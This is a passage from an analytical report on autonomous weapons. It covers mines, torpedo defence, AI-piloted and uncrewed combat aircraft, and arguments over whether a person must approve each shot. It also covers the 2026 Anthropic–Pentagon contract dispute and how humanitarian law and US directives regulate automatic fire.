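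These risks also grow with time. Suppose that, on average, a submarine the navy does not want to sink comes within range of a minefield once every five years. The chance of at least one such visit is under 2% in a month but 33% in two years. By then, the commander who laid the field may have left and the war may be over.

An automatic search for ships on the surface is riskier. The US Navy's Tomahawk anti-ship missile of the 1980s flew to a ship's estimated position and, if it found nothing there, searched the area the ship could have reached. A ship sailing at 30 knots for half an hour could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,400 square kilometres, which might also contain tankers and fishing boats. The Navy retired the missile without using it in combat. LOCAAS, which Work also describes, was a small weapon designed to hunt missile launchers on land. The Pentagon tested it but never fielded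 it, because officials feared the risk of hitting the wrong target would rise as the search grew longer or wider.

### Successors and submarine hunters

The US Navy has retired CAPTOR and wants a replacement called Hammerhead. Janes' *General Dynamics Mission Systems to prototype Hammerhead encapsulated mine* reports that Hammerhead will use the newer MK 54 torpedo against submarines in water too deep for the Navy's existing shallow-water mines. The PMK-2, a Russian-designed torpedo mine, is reportedly in service with both Russia and China.

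Uncrewed vessels can instead follow a submarine without attacking it. Sea Hunter, a prototype from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, can sail the open ocean for months at a time without a crew. *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment* (Klare, 2023) describes it as one of the autonomous weapons systems the US Navy is testing. But its designers gave it no weapons, so despite its autonomy it does not meet the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon system.

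| System | Searches | Tracks | Fires without an operator's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTOR | Yes, from a fixed position | Yes, after releasing its torpedo | Yes, at submarines |
| Hammerhead (prototype) | Yes, from a fixed position | Yes, after releasing its torpedo | Yes, if it works as CAPTOR did |
| Sea Hunter (prototype) | Yes, over a wide area | Yes, possibly for weeks | No, it is unarmed |
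| Anti-torpedo torpedo | Yes, near the ship | Yes | Possibly, at torpedoes |

Sea Hunter also avoids much of the communication problem because it sails on the surface and can use radio. It can report a contact to an officer and keep following while the officer decides. A navy could put torpedoes on a similar vessel without giving up human approval. Jamming might cut the link, but designers could make the vessel hold its fire in that case.

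### Stopping a torpedo or sinking the submarine

A ship under torpedo attack can tow a decoy that sounds like a ship, or fire a small torpedo at the incoming one. The US Navy put such interceptors on several aircraft carriers but suspended the programme in 2018. The case for automating these interceptors is much like the case for Phalanx. An incoming torpedo has nobody aboard, it will probably hit the ship unless something stops it, and the crew may hear it late. A mistaken shot might waste only the interceptor, as long as no friendly submarine or diver is nearby.

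Sinking the submarine is a separate act. If it fires from 10 kilometres away and its torpedo travels at 50 knots, the torpedo reaches the ship in about six and a half minutes. A submarine moving at 10 knots can be 2 kilometres from the launch point by then, so it could be anywhere in an area of over 12 square kilometres. The torpedo's direction is a poor guide to the submarine's position because the torpedo may have turned on the way. The ship has to find and identify the submarine again, and it may find a different one.

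Attacking the submarine can still help protect the ship. Some torpedoes receive steering commands through a wire, and a submarine crew that hears a torpedo coming may cut the wire and flee. Sinking the submarine also prevents a second attack. These are good military reasons for a captain to fire back quickly, but they don't change the fact that a submarine, unlike a torpedo, has a crew. The ship's automatic setting can stop the incoming torpedo while the captain considers whether to kill them.

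### Who flies, who advises and who fires

An aircraft can be called "autonomous" because software flies it, recommends which target to shoot and when, or releases the weapon. An aircraft that flies itself may still need a person's permission to release a weapon. A recommendation leaves the choice to the pilot, although the pilot may follow it without checking.

The American trials of the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16, mainly tested flying. DARPA (2026) credits the aircraft's earlier flights with proving that an AI agent could pilot a fighter in a dogfight. Copp (2024) reported in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* that in May 2024 the aircraft carried the US Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, at more than 550 miles an hour as it pursued a crewed jet.

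In April 2026, the X-62 used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a crewed T-38 jet under AI control. It completed 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*. An intercept here means flying into position, and nobody fired at the T-38. Even if the software had no failures in 27 attempts, its true failure rate could be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. The target was also known in advance, so the trial did not test whether the software could tell an enemy from an ally.

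Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that a parallel set of flights tested rules to keep the aircraft within limits set by its users. The Air Force announced both sets of results only in August, according to D'Urso (2026) in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*.

DARPA and the Air Force have since moved this work to ordinary F-16s, in which a pilot can switch between human and AI control. They now want to test combat beyond visual range. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes mock dogfights at close range as routine for AI. General James Valpiani, who then ran DARPA's programme, said in July 2026 that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs in the confusion of a real war, and how far people can trust it there. At long range, the harder problem may be identifying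 the other aircraft, which skilful flying does not solve.

### Missile shots by uncrewed aircraft

Several uncrewed combat aircraft have now released live weapons. None of the tests in the table involved a target with people aboard.

| Aircraft and weapon | Date | Target | Who authorised release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kızılelma (Turkey), Gökdoğan missile | November 2025 | Jet drone, destroyed | Not public |
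| MQ-28 (Australia), AIM-120 missile | Announced December 2025 | Jet drone, destroyed | Operator aboard an E-7A radar aircraft |
| YFQ-44A (US), AIM-120 missile | Announced July 2026 | Simulated | Human operator, according to the Air Force |
| YFQ-42A (US), AIM-120 missile | Announced November 2026 | Simulated | Human operator, under the same policy |
| MQ-28, guided bomb | Announced December 2026 | Ground target | Boeing operator on the ground |

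The clearest public account is of the first MQ-28 shot. Boeing (2025), which makes the aircraft, says the crew of an F/A-18F fighter identified and tracked the target and shared the data. The MQ-28 moved into position, and an operator on the E-7A authorised the attack. Boeing calls this an "autonomous weapon engagement", but in this report's terms a human was in the loop. The operator relied on an identification made in another aircraft, so a bad data link could have misled them.

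The Australian Department of Defence's *Funding boost for Australian-made Ghost Bat* (2025) confirms that the missile destroyed the drone and announces about A$1.4 billion towards making the Ghost Bat operational. In the later bomb test, the aircraft chose a suitable release position and the operator then approved the attack, according to Newdick and Rogoway's *Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat Drops Its First Air-To-Ground Weapon* (2026).

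Baykar, the Turkish maker of Kızılelma, has been less specific. Baykar's *A New Chapter in Aviation History!* (2025) says the aircraft detected the target with its own radar and hit it, but does not identify who approved the shot. According to Turkish Minute (2025), the company said the aircraft had used the missile independently against a target outside its operator's line of sight. "Independently" could mean that it needed no other aircraft's radar or no permission. Baykar also claimed to have the first uncrewed platform to show air-to-air combat capability, but European Security & Defence (2025) notes that an American MQ-9 shot down a target drone in 2017. Turkey's first three Kızılelmas entered service on 19 November 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye’s Kızılelma unmanned fighter jet enters service*.

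The two American aircraft belong to the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, which is building uncrewed jets to fly with crewed fighters. The Air Force has ordered both into production and wants at least 500 by 2032, according to Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*. Each aircraft fired its missile at a "digital target" rather than a physical one, according to D'Urso (2026), in *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time*, and Stassis (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*. The tests show that the aircraft can launch a missile, but they are weaker evidence that it can hit a physical target.

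The Air Force's policy leaves open how the human decision to release a weapon relates to the aircraft's autonomous firing sequence. The U.S. Air Force release *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* says that these aircraft will not use weapons autonomously and that the decision to release a weapon rests "exclusively with a human operator". In the same release, General Dale White, who manages major weapons programmes, says the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

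Both statements can be true if the pilot picks a particular enemy aircraft and the software chooses the best moment to fire. That weapon would be semi-autonomous. If the pilot could instead order the aircraft to shoot any fighter that entered a certain area in the next 20 minutes, the weapon would be autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, and the first promise would mean much less.

### After the missile leaves

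Pilots of crewed fighters already leave part of the attack to a machine. A pilot firing an AIM-120 at long range chooses a target on a display. The missile first flies towards the target's predicted position, taking corrections by radio, and then switches on its own radar and homes in. Such fire-and-forget weapons are semi-autonomous in Work's classification.

Suppose a missile averages 1,000 metres a second and its target is 60 kilometres away, approaching at 300 metres a second. They meet after 46 seconds. If the missile's radar switches on 15 kilometres from the target, the missile guides itself for the last 12 seconds. If the radio link fails 10 seconds after launch, the target flies more than a further 7 kilometres before the radar switches on, and may have turned. If an allied jet is near the predicted position, the missile could home in on that jet instead.

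The pilot therefore has to judge which aircraft to attack, what else might be nearby when the missile arrives, and whether the identification is reliable enough to hold despite any changes over 46 seconds. Once the missile is homing by itself, the pilot may be unable to reverse the decision. The same applies to a missile from an uncrewed aircraft, so putting a person in charge of release does not keep that person in control until impact.

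### How these targets differ from missiles

| | Incoming missile | Submarine | Fighter aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Often seconds | Minutes to hours, less after it attacks | Minutes at long range, seconds in a dogfight |
| Certainty of identity | High for a fast sea-skimmer | Often low; no IFF | Varies; IFF can fail |
| Surrender or retreat | Impossible for most | Can surface or leave | Can turn back; surrender is hard to signal |
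| Civilians | Falling wreckage; airliners mistaken for missiles | Few under water, many ships above | Airliners nearby, people below |
| Cost of waiting | The ship may be hit | The hunter may lose contact | The fighter may shoot first |

Surrender is rare, but it does happen. In August 1941 the crew of a British aircraft attacked the German submarine U-570 after it surfaced, and stopped when the submarine's crew showed a white flag. A CAPTOR mine could not have recognised the flag, and a submerged crew would not know there was anything to surrender to. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, protects people who have clearly surrendered, but enemy forces that are merely retreating remain lawful targets. Retreat still matters, because a commander may be content to drive a submarine away from a convoy.

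The cost of waiting depends mostly on whether the hunter can keep track of the target. If it loses a submarine moving at 10 knots for half an hour, it has about 270 square kilometres to search. The threshold formula from the previous section shows how much this can change the decision. Suppose a suspected submarine carries 50 people and a nearby ship carries 200:

- **The hunter is about to lose contact.** If the submarine is hostile, it has a 20% chance of sinking the ship, an expected loss of 40 lives. Firing does less harm than waiting if the probability that it is hostile is above 56%.
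- **The hunter can follow for another hour.** If the chance of an attack in that hour is only 1%, the expected loss falls to 2 lives and the threshold rises to 96%.

A better tracker can therefore substitute for a faster decision to fire. The formula also counts the submarine's crew only if they are harmless, so it gives no weight to the lives of enemy sailors. Anyone who thinks those lives should count will want a higher threshold.

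A fighter pilot has less time to wait, though the advantage of firing first is easy to overstate. Suppose two fighters armed with the missile described above fly towards each other, each at 300 metres a second. One fires automatically at 60 kilometres, and the other fires 10 seconds later, after a person approves. The first missile hits after 46 seconds. By then the second missile is 7 kilometres from its target and guiding itself, so the fighter that fired first may be destroyed too. Firing first mainly lets that fighter turn away 10 seconds earlier.

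In a dogfight, an opponent may be in a pilot's sights for less than a second, and software could time that shot far better than a person. But the pilot usually has more time beforehand to decide whether the aircraft is an enemy. Speed is therefore a much stronger argument for automating the moment of firing than for automating the choice of target.

### Does the crew call for a separate decision?

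Supporters of more automation can point out that enemy warships and fighters are lawful targets in war, crew included, and that an attacker has no general duty to offer a chance to surrender first. These machines are also easier to recognise than people, because few civilians use them. Some writers argue that better software could reduce mistaken identity, citing an analysis of Afghanistan in which misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties inflicted by US forces. People made most of those mistakes. But that war was fought largely among civilians on land, so the evidence supports better identification in general more than automatic attacks on submarines. The strongest argument for automation may be that the defender's own crew could die while an officer is still checking the target.

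Opponents of letting a weapon attack these targets on its own can accept that an enemy crew are lawful targets. But whether a fighter is an enemy depends on the political and legal situation as well as the type of aircraft. The same aircraft may belong to a neutral country, or be flying home after a ceasefire that the weapon cannot learn about. Sinking a submarine during a crisis, before a war has made such an attack lawful, could start that war. Much of this uncertainty is gone when a missile is heading for a ship, because someone has attacked or appears to have, but a submarine on patrol has not attacked, and its captain might still turn round.

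Submarines and fighter aircraft have crews, so a mistaken or unnecessary shot could kill people. This removes one usual reason for letting a machine decide to fire, that an error would destroy only an object, but it does not alone settle who should decide. The other usual reason, lack of time, is weak for a submarine that a hunter can follow and for an aircraft at long range. A person can then choose the particular submarine or formation and leave the pursuit and timing to software.

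CAPTOR does not fit that arrangement, since nobody knows in advance which submarine it will attack. The best defence of its use is that a commander decided to close a stretch of deep water during a declared war, warned neutral navies, and set the mine to disable itself after a fixed time, so any crew that entered would have had a chance to stay out.

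## Whether a person must approve each shot

A commander who lays a CAPTOR mine or switches a Phalanx gun to automatic has decided to use force, but has not chosen which submarine or missile the weapon will attack. People disagree about whether someone must also approve each attack. Most of their arguments depend on what the shot will hit, so a good reason to require approval before killing a person may be a poor reason to require it before shooting down a missile.

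### Reasons to require approval

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2020), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control*, group the arguments for human control under four concerns, taken from Heyns's 2013 report to the UN: obeying the law, holding someone responsible, respecting human dignity and keeping the peace. The table also includes the unreliability of machines, which Amoroso and Tamburrini treat mainly as a legal problem. Its entries are rough judgements.

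| Reason for approval | Missile | Uncrewed drone | Crewed aircraft | Person on the ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal judgement in context | Weak | Moderate, strong over a town | Strong | Very strong |
| Human dignity | None | None | Strong | Strong |
| Accountability | Weak, unless the label is wrong | Weak, unless the label is wrong | Strong | Strong |
| Unreliable machines | Weak for a fast sea-skimmer | Moderate | Strong in mixed traffic | Very strong |
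| Starting or widening a war | Weak, except for a rocket still climbing | Moderate | Strong | Strong |

**Legal judgement.** When a missile is about to hit a ship, the officer has little to consider except whether it really is a missile and where the debris will fall. A crewed aircraft requires more judgement, because the pilot may be neutral, lost or flying home after a ceasefire. Clues on the ground are even harder to interpret. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, gives the example of a child crouching by a road, who could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to confuse a sensor. Those conditions make it easier to identify the right aircraft, but they don't settle whether software should decide to kill the pilot.

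The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that soldiers break the law out of fear, anger and frustration, which robots do not feel. The Vincennes case supports his argument, since the crew misread correct data during a gun battle. Ramos's own mistake supports it less clearly. In 2009 his snipers, machine-gun team and intercepted radio messages all indicated that an enemy was approaching. He authorised fire at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. A machine given the same reports might have fired too. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions between the sources could have helped, which is a reason to give the person better information and leave the decision to them.

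According to the **dignity** argument, only a human being should decide to end a human life, even if a machine would never make a mistake. The argument has no force when the target is a missile or drone. Amoroso and Tamburrini extend it to decisions about people's property, but it is hard to see whose dignity suffers when software destroys a drone. If the target is a crewed aircraft, a defender of automation can answer that an officer who approves a shot after looking at a symbol for five seconds hardly treats the pilot with more respect than software does. That is a fair criticism of hurried approval, but it does not apply to an officer who has several minutes and can call the pilot or let the aircraft turn back.

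**Accountability.** When a person approves a shot, investigators know whom to question. Ramos told his commander immediately that the decision had been his. When software fires without approval, the commander, the manufacturer, the programmers and the officials who reviewed the weapon can each blame someone else, and a prosecutor may be unable to prove that any of them acted with intent, knowledge or recklessness. This matters little if the shot only wastes an interceptor, but a great deal if it hits an airliner that the software mistook for a missile.

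Approval can also put the blame on the wrong people. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado approved the shot but had little information besides a wrong label. A captain who signs and activates a narrow firing rule is just as easy to identify as an operator who presses a button. Against missiles, a named author for the rule and a good record may be enough. Against crewed aircraft they are less satisfactory, because the captain can truthfully say that nobody had that particular aircraft in mind.

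The argument that a person should approve each shot because machines are unreliable is stronger or weaker depending on how hard the target is to identify and who is aboard it. The argument may weaken as software improves. It also supports approval only if the person has some way to discover the machine's error, which operators often lack.

Heyns worried that automation would make wars easier to start and too fast for people to control. Destroying a missile already in flight does little to escalate a conflict, but hitting another country's rocket soon after launch could start one. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. An Iranian commander said his forces had chosen not to fire at a crewed American aircraft nearby.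 If he was right, a person's decision about what to shoot at helped limit the incident.

### Reasons not to

The simplest objection to requiring approval for each shot is that a fast missile or a large drone raid can leave too little time for a person to give it. But this justifies automatic fire only against targets that leave too little time, not against a submarine that a ship can follow for an hour. Even against missiles, a captain can make much of the decision in advance by writing a narrow firing rule.

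Machines may also make fewer mistakes in narrow tasks. No officer could calculate a rocket's impact point as well as Iron Dome does. But copies of the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose 100 batteries each meet one strange track a day. If officers wrongly fire at 1 in 100, independently of one another, they average one mistake a day and will almost never make ten. Suppose software instead gets every track right on 199 days out of 200 and every track wrong on the other day. It averages only half a mistake a day, but on the bad day all 100 batteries fire at harmless aircraft, and a neighbouring country could easily take that for an attack.

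A third argument is that opponents will automate anyway. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that the US military is pursuing more autonomy for armed drone swarms and underwater vehicles to compete with rivals such as China. A country that requires a person to approve each shot could lose aircraft to an enemy that doesn't. Both sides might prefer a limit, but neither could easily check the other's software settings.

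This is a strong argument for fast defences against automated weapons. It is a weaker argument for attacking crews automatically, because an enemy that replaces its pilots with software gives the defender more targets with nobody aboard. The defender would still need to tell crewed targets from uncrewed ones, and a crewed fighter may look the same as an uncrewed one on radar.

### Control that varies with target, place and time

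Amoroso and Tamburrini reject a single rule for every weapon. Forbidding all automatic fire would disarm Phalanx when a ship most needed it. Relying on a veto everywhere would invite automation bias, and limits set before launch can go out of date if, for example, civilians enter the area. They propose a strict default, with exceptions that states would have to agree on. It uses a five-step scale adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

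| Who does what | Where they would allow it |
|---|---|
| A person selects the target and attacks | Everywhere |
| Software suggests targets and a person chooses | Everywhere |
| Software selects a target and a person approves | If communications are poor, for targets planned in advance or in simple settings such as the high seas |
| Software selects and fires, and a person can veto | Purely defensive weapons against objects, such as Phalanx and Iron Dome |
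| Software selects and fires with no further human part | Only within an area and time so narrow that each decision reliably traces back to a person |

They would let tanks use Trophy under supervision, but not among large numbers of civilians. A CAPTOR minefield left active for two years would fail their test, even on the high seas, because nobody could approve its shots and the period is too long.

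Amoroso and Tamburrini's earlier report, *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, presents the exceptions as if-then rules about what the weapon attacks or protects, where it operates and how it behaves. Loitering, swarming and learned decision-making are reasons for more human control because they make a weapon less predictable.

The earlier version allows a human veto to replace approval of each shot for weapons that defend "human-occupied sites or vehicles". This would seem to include a Phalanx firing at a piloted aircraft, since the ship has people aboard. The 2020 version allows this only for "anti-materiel" weapons, which leaves unclear whether an aircraft with a pilot inside is materiel. Their argument from dignity suggests that it should not count as materiel. A clearer exception would cover only targets with nobody aboard.

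The strict default would also prevent a navy that followed the proposal from using Phalanx in automatic mode until states agreed on the list of exceptions.

### When token control becomes normal

Bode and Watts argue that air defence has already lowered the standard for human control, which they say has become "meaningless" in two ways. The speed and complexity of the system leave the operator unable to deliberate at the moment of firing. Armed forces have also handed one task after another to machines over the decades, and have come to regard the operator's small remaining role as appropriate without openly defending it. They fear that governments could sign a treaty requiring meaningful human control and treat the sort of control a Patriot operator has as sufficient.

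Some of the debate fits this account. Amoroso and Tamburrini want more human control, but they reject the strictest rule partly because weapons like Phalanx "have long been considered acceptable". They also cite a 2014 statement by a group campaigning for limits on military robots, which said such weapons work in uncluttered surroundings under "constant vigilant human evaluation". But Patriot crews in 2003 had crowded skies, and Hawley doubts that anyone can stay vigilant for a whole watch. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who are more favourable to autonomy, mention Patriot and close-in guns in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* to show how long militaries have used autonomy.

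It is harder to show that past practice caused today's attitudes. Navies might accept a small human role in firing a close-in gun only because missiles leave so little time. A better test is whether they accept the same role when there is plenty of time. Some Aegis crews keep the firing key off, which is evidence that navies don't always accept it.

Bode and Watts want governments to disclose how they operate existing systems, and they consider human control at the moment of use decisive. That standard would be very hard to meet with a gun as fast as Phalanx. The navy would have to either give up automatic fire or count the decisions people made before switching the gun on as human control. Amoroso and Tamburrini's exceptions allow more room for these earlier decisions, which is probably unavoidable for last-second defence. Bode and Watts warn that armed forces could then count earlier decisions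 as human control everywhere.

### From missiles to launchers to crews

Automatic fire at a missile heading for a city has an unusually good justification. The attack has begun, nobody is aboard, there are only seconds to respond, and few other objects move in the same way. Permission could spread through a series of steps, each of which removes part of that justification:

1. **Attack drones.** There is still nobody aboard, but a slow drone leaves more time and is easier to confuse with a friendly one. Commanders would need evidence that the software can tell them apart, or a raid too large for individual approval.
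2. **Surveillance drones.** These may not be attacking anything. Someone has to judge whether destroying one is worth the political risk.
3. **Launchers.** Software can extend a missile's path backwards to estimate where it came from, much as Iron Dome extends a rocket's path forwards. The extra programming may be modest. But the launcher may have a crew and stand beside a house, and an error of 200 metres could move the strike from one to the other. Even if the launcher drives off within minutes, a person may have time to look.
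4. **Crewed aircraft and vessels that are attacking.** Here the commander must justify letting software decide to kill people. A lack of time might do so in an extreme case, such as an aircraft diving at a ship.
5. **Crewed aircraft and vessels that have not attacked.** The commander also needs grounds for believing that they are hostile and that an attack would be lawful. Software has little information about either.

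An uncrewed launcher or fighter would avoid the objection from dignity, though not the risks to people nearby or of a wider war.

Automatic fire could spread from missiles to other targets without anyone proposing it. An Aegis captain might delete one condition from a rule after a frightening night, and words such as "threat" and "air target" cover both missiles and piloted aircraft. Attackers may also fire from further away, which makes destroying the launcher more attractive than intercepting each missile. A navy can still choose to limit automatic fire to missiles, because the same Aegis ship can require a person's approval before firing at aircraft.

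### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A contract dispute in 2026 was partly about the limits of automatic fire. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, an AI language model made by the American company Anthropic, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

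The Pentagon and Anthropic used different definitions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described fully autonomous weapons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate the selection and engagement of targets. A missile defence that fires by itself but can be stopped by an officer is an autonomous weapon system under the Pentagon's definition, but is not clearly "fully autonomous" under Amodei's. Horowitz and Kahn, both former Pentagon officials, attribute the rupture partly to this difference.

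Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026). Phalanx already counts as an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, so Parnell was presumably using the term more narrowly.

Amodei wrote that such weapons "may prove critical" to national defence and did not oppose them in principle. He argued that today's most advanced AI is too unreliable to run them and lacks the judgement of trained troops, and that proper guardrails do not exist. Better technology would weaken much of this objection. Horowitz and Kahn also question what a language model would add to a weapon, which needs narrow software that can run on board and that engineers can test thoroughly.

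The best-known part of the dispute concerns a hypothetical missile attack. In *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, Albergotti (2026) reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had asked whether Anthropic would refuse to help stop hypersonic missiles heading for the United States. People familiar with the administration said Amodei told the Pentagon to check with the company during the attack. In a defence official's account in the Inquirer, the threat was an intercontinental missile and Amodei said officials could call and "we'd work it out". Anthropic called the accusation "patently false" and said every draft of its contract had allowed missile defence.

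Michael told the court that the exchange took place on 4 December 2025 and that Anthropic said the Pentagon would have to call "in real time" for an exception. His public account is closer to Anthropic's. On a podcast, he recalled the company offering exceptions for the missile and then for a drone swarm. Pirate Wires quotes him as saying that the missile exception came with a condition, "just call me every time". Michael and Anthropic therefore agree that the company was willing to allow missile defence, but disagree about whether each use would need a call.

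The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on military operations beyond its usage policy. That does not rule out that someone mentioned a call. But Anthropic could neither see the military's prompts nor shut down a model once the Pentagon had it, so a duty to call Anthropic would have been a contractual promise that the company had no technical means to enforce.

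In Michael's scenario the defenders have 90 seconds. Telephoning a company would be absurd, but an officer on duty might still have time to act. If each approval took 10 seconds, one officer could approve up to nine shots, or fewer given the interceptors' flight time. Michael's stronger point was that a person may be unable to identify the object, in which case approval would add little.

He also said that making exceptions "doesn't work", because he could not predict every use of AI for the next 20 years. He is right that a list of scenarios will always have gaps. An exception for any uncrewed weapon already flying towards a defended place would close many of them. "All lawful uses" goes much further, since it could cover any target the law permits, from missiles to crews. The missile example is a much better argument for the narrower exception than for the wider clause.

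Michael said the military was developing procedures to allow different levels of autonomy according to risk, and he considered an intercept in space low-risk. This is close in principle to Amoroso and Tamburrini's graduated control. Much of the remaining disagreement was over who sets the levels. Defense Secretary Hegseth told Amodei that no company would dictate the terms of the Pentagon's operational decisions, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). Amodei accepted that the military makes those decisions and could choose another supplier, but he would not sell Claude for a use he considered unsafe. The Pentagon offered new wording, but a person familiar with the talks told CBS News that Anthropic saw "escape hatches" in it that would let either side set the restrictions aside.

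On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk. The district court ruled in August that this was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

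The litigation is about the government's treatment of a supplier, not whether a person must approve each shot, but the software's reliability came up at the appeals hearing in May. Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. They suggested this could justify the Pentagon's distrust of Anthropic. The company had given much the same reason for keeping Claude out of fully autonomous weapons.

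## Where law and policy draw the line

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to every weapon. IHL does not require a person to approve each shot. Its duties fall on the people who plan or decide on an attack, including a captain who writes a firing rule for a Phalanx gun and switches the gun to automatic mode.

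### Interceptors under the law of armed conflict

The most detailed rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States, Israel and Turkey have not joined it, though its basic principles bind them as customary law. The protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence", so defensive weapons fall under the same rules as offensive ones.

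The principle of distinction allows attacks only on military objectives, and an anti-ship missile is plainly one. With an automatic weapon, the captain has to judge in advance whether anything else is likely to match the weapon's firing rule. In the earlier strait example, helicopters and departing airliners would also have matched if the minimum speed had been lower. A captain who knew that and activated the rule anyway would have trouble arguing that the attack was directed only at military objectives.

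If there is doubt about how a normally civilian object, such as a house or a school, is being used, the protocol requires forces to presume that the use is civilian. This rule does not clearly cover an unidentified radar track, because the doubt is about what the object is. Still, a crew that presumes every unknown track beside a busy air corridor is hostile will usually be wrong, because most aircraft there are civilian.

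The duty to take precautions requires commanders to do everything feasible to verify a target, and to cancel an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military. What is feasible depends on the time and information available. An officer with 15 seconds to stop a missile can check very little, while one who can follow a submarine for an hour can check much more. The same captain might therefore lawfully let software decide whether to fire at the missile, but break the law by letting it decide whether to fire at the submarine. Against missiles, the crew has to take most of the precautions beforehand. They can study airline schedules, test the IFF equipment, narrow the rule for firing and make sure that somebody can stop the system.

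Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. For an interceptor, much of that harm comes from falling debris. Suppose missiles are heading for an airfield, and each interception over the neighbouring town kills 0.2 people on average. One interception may be easy to justify if it saves several aircraft, but if the automatic mode makes 50 in a night, the expected toll is ten deaths. The commander who switches the mode on is deciding about the whole raid, and should weigh those ten expected deaths against the protection of the airfield. If the missiles were heading for the town itself, intercepting them would normally save civilians, so proportionality would seldom forbid it.

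Lawyers disagree about whether these rules protect a defender's own civilians from the defender's debris. Human rights law and national law may protect them instead. The protocol also requires armies, where feasible, to keep military objectives away from densely populated areas, which affects where a battery should be placed.

Friendly fire largely falls outside these rules, because they protect civilians and enemies who can no longer fight, not the shooter's own side. When a Patriot battery killed the crew of a British Tornado in 2003, the incident therefore raised questions of safety and discipline more than of international humanitarian law. A weapon could pass a strict legal review and still be dangerous to friendly pilots.

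Torpedo-releasing mines also come under an older treaty, a 1907 Hague convention that forbids torpedoes that remain dangerous after they miss. The convention also requires anchored mines that explode on contact to become harmless if they break loose, but this rule does not clearly cover a mine that detects a submarine by sound and then releases a torpedo.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

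US policy adds a layer of approval. A 2023 Department of Defense directive requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". Just Security notes that American diplomats explained in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately flexible, because the right level depends on the weapon's surroundings. The phrase does not require someone to control the weapon constantly. A captain could exercise the required judgement by writing a careful rule for Phalanx before any missile appears.

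The Pentagon normally requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon twice, before formal development and again before it enters service. Its policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon both times, joined by the research chief for the first approval and the acquisition chief for the second. They check, among other things, that the weapon will finish its engagements within the time and area its commander intends, or else stop or request further instructions. Before the weapon enters service, tests must also show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

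Several kinds of weapon do not need the senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, if they have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people on them, or crewed ships, vehicles and aircraft, against "materiel targets" in urgent or saturation attacks.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels against materiel targets.
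- Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel targets.

These weapons still need testing, trained operators, a legal review and clear controls for switching functions on and off. The directive's definition of minimising failures expressly rules out seeking the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets.

The exemptions depend heavily on the word "materiel", whose definition the directive leaves to the Pentagon's dictionary. That definition has traditionally included ships, tanks and aircraft. On that reading, a fighter jet is a materiel target even with a pilot inside, so the exemption separates machines from people whom a weapon targets directly, rather than missiles from crewed aircraft.

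Phalanx on a crewed warship fits the second exemption, whether it fires at a missile or at a piloted aircraft diving at the ship. The exemption applies only to "attempted" attacks, so it does not cover firing at an aircraft on patrol that has not attacked. A commander who wanted automatic fire at such aircraft would need specific approval.

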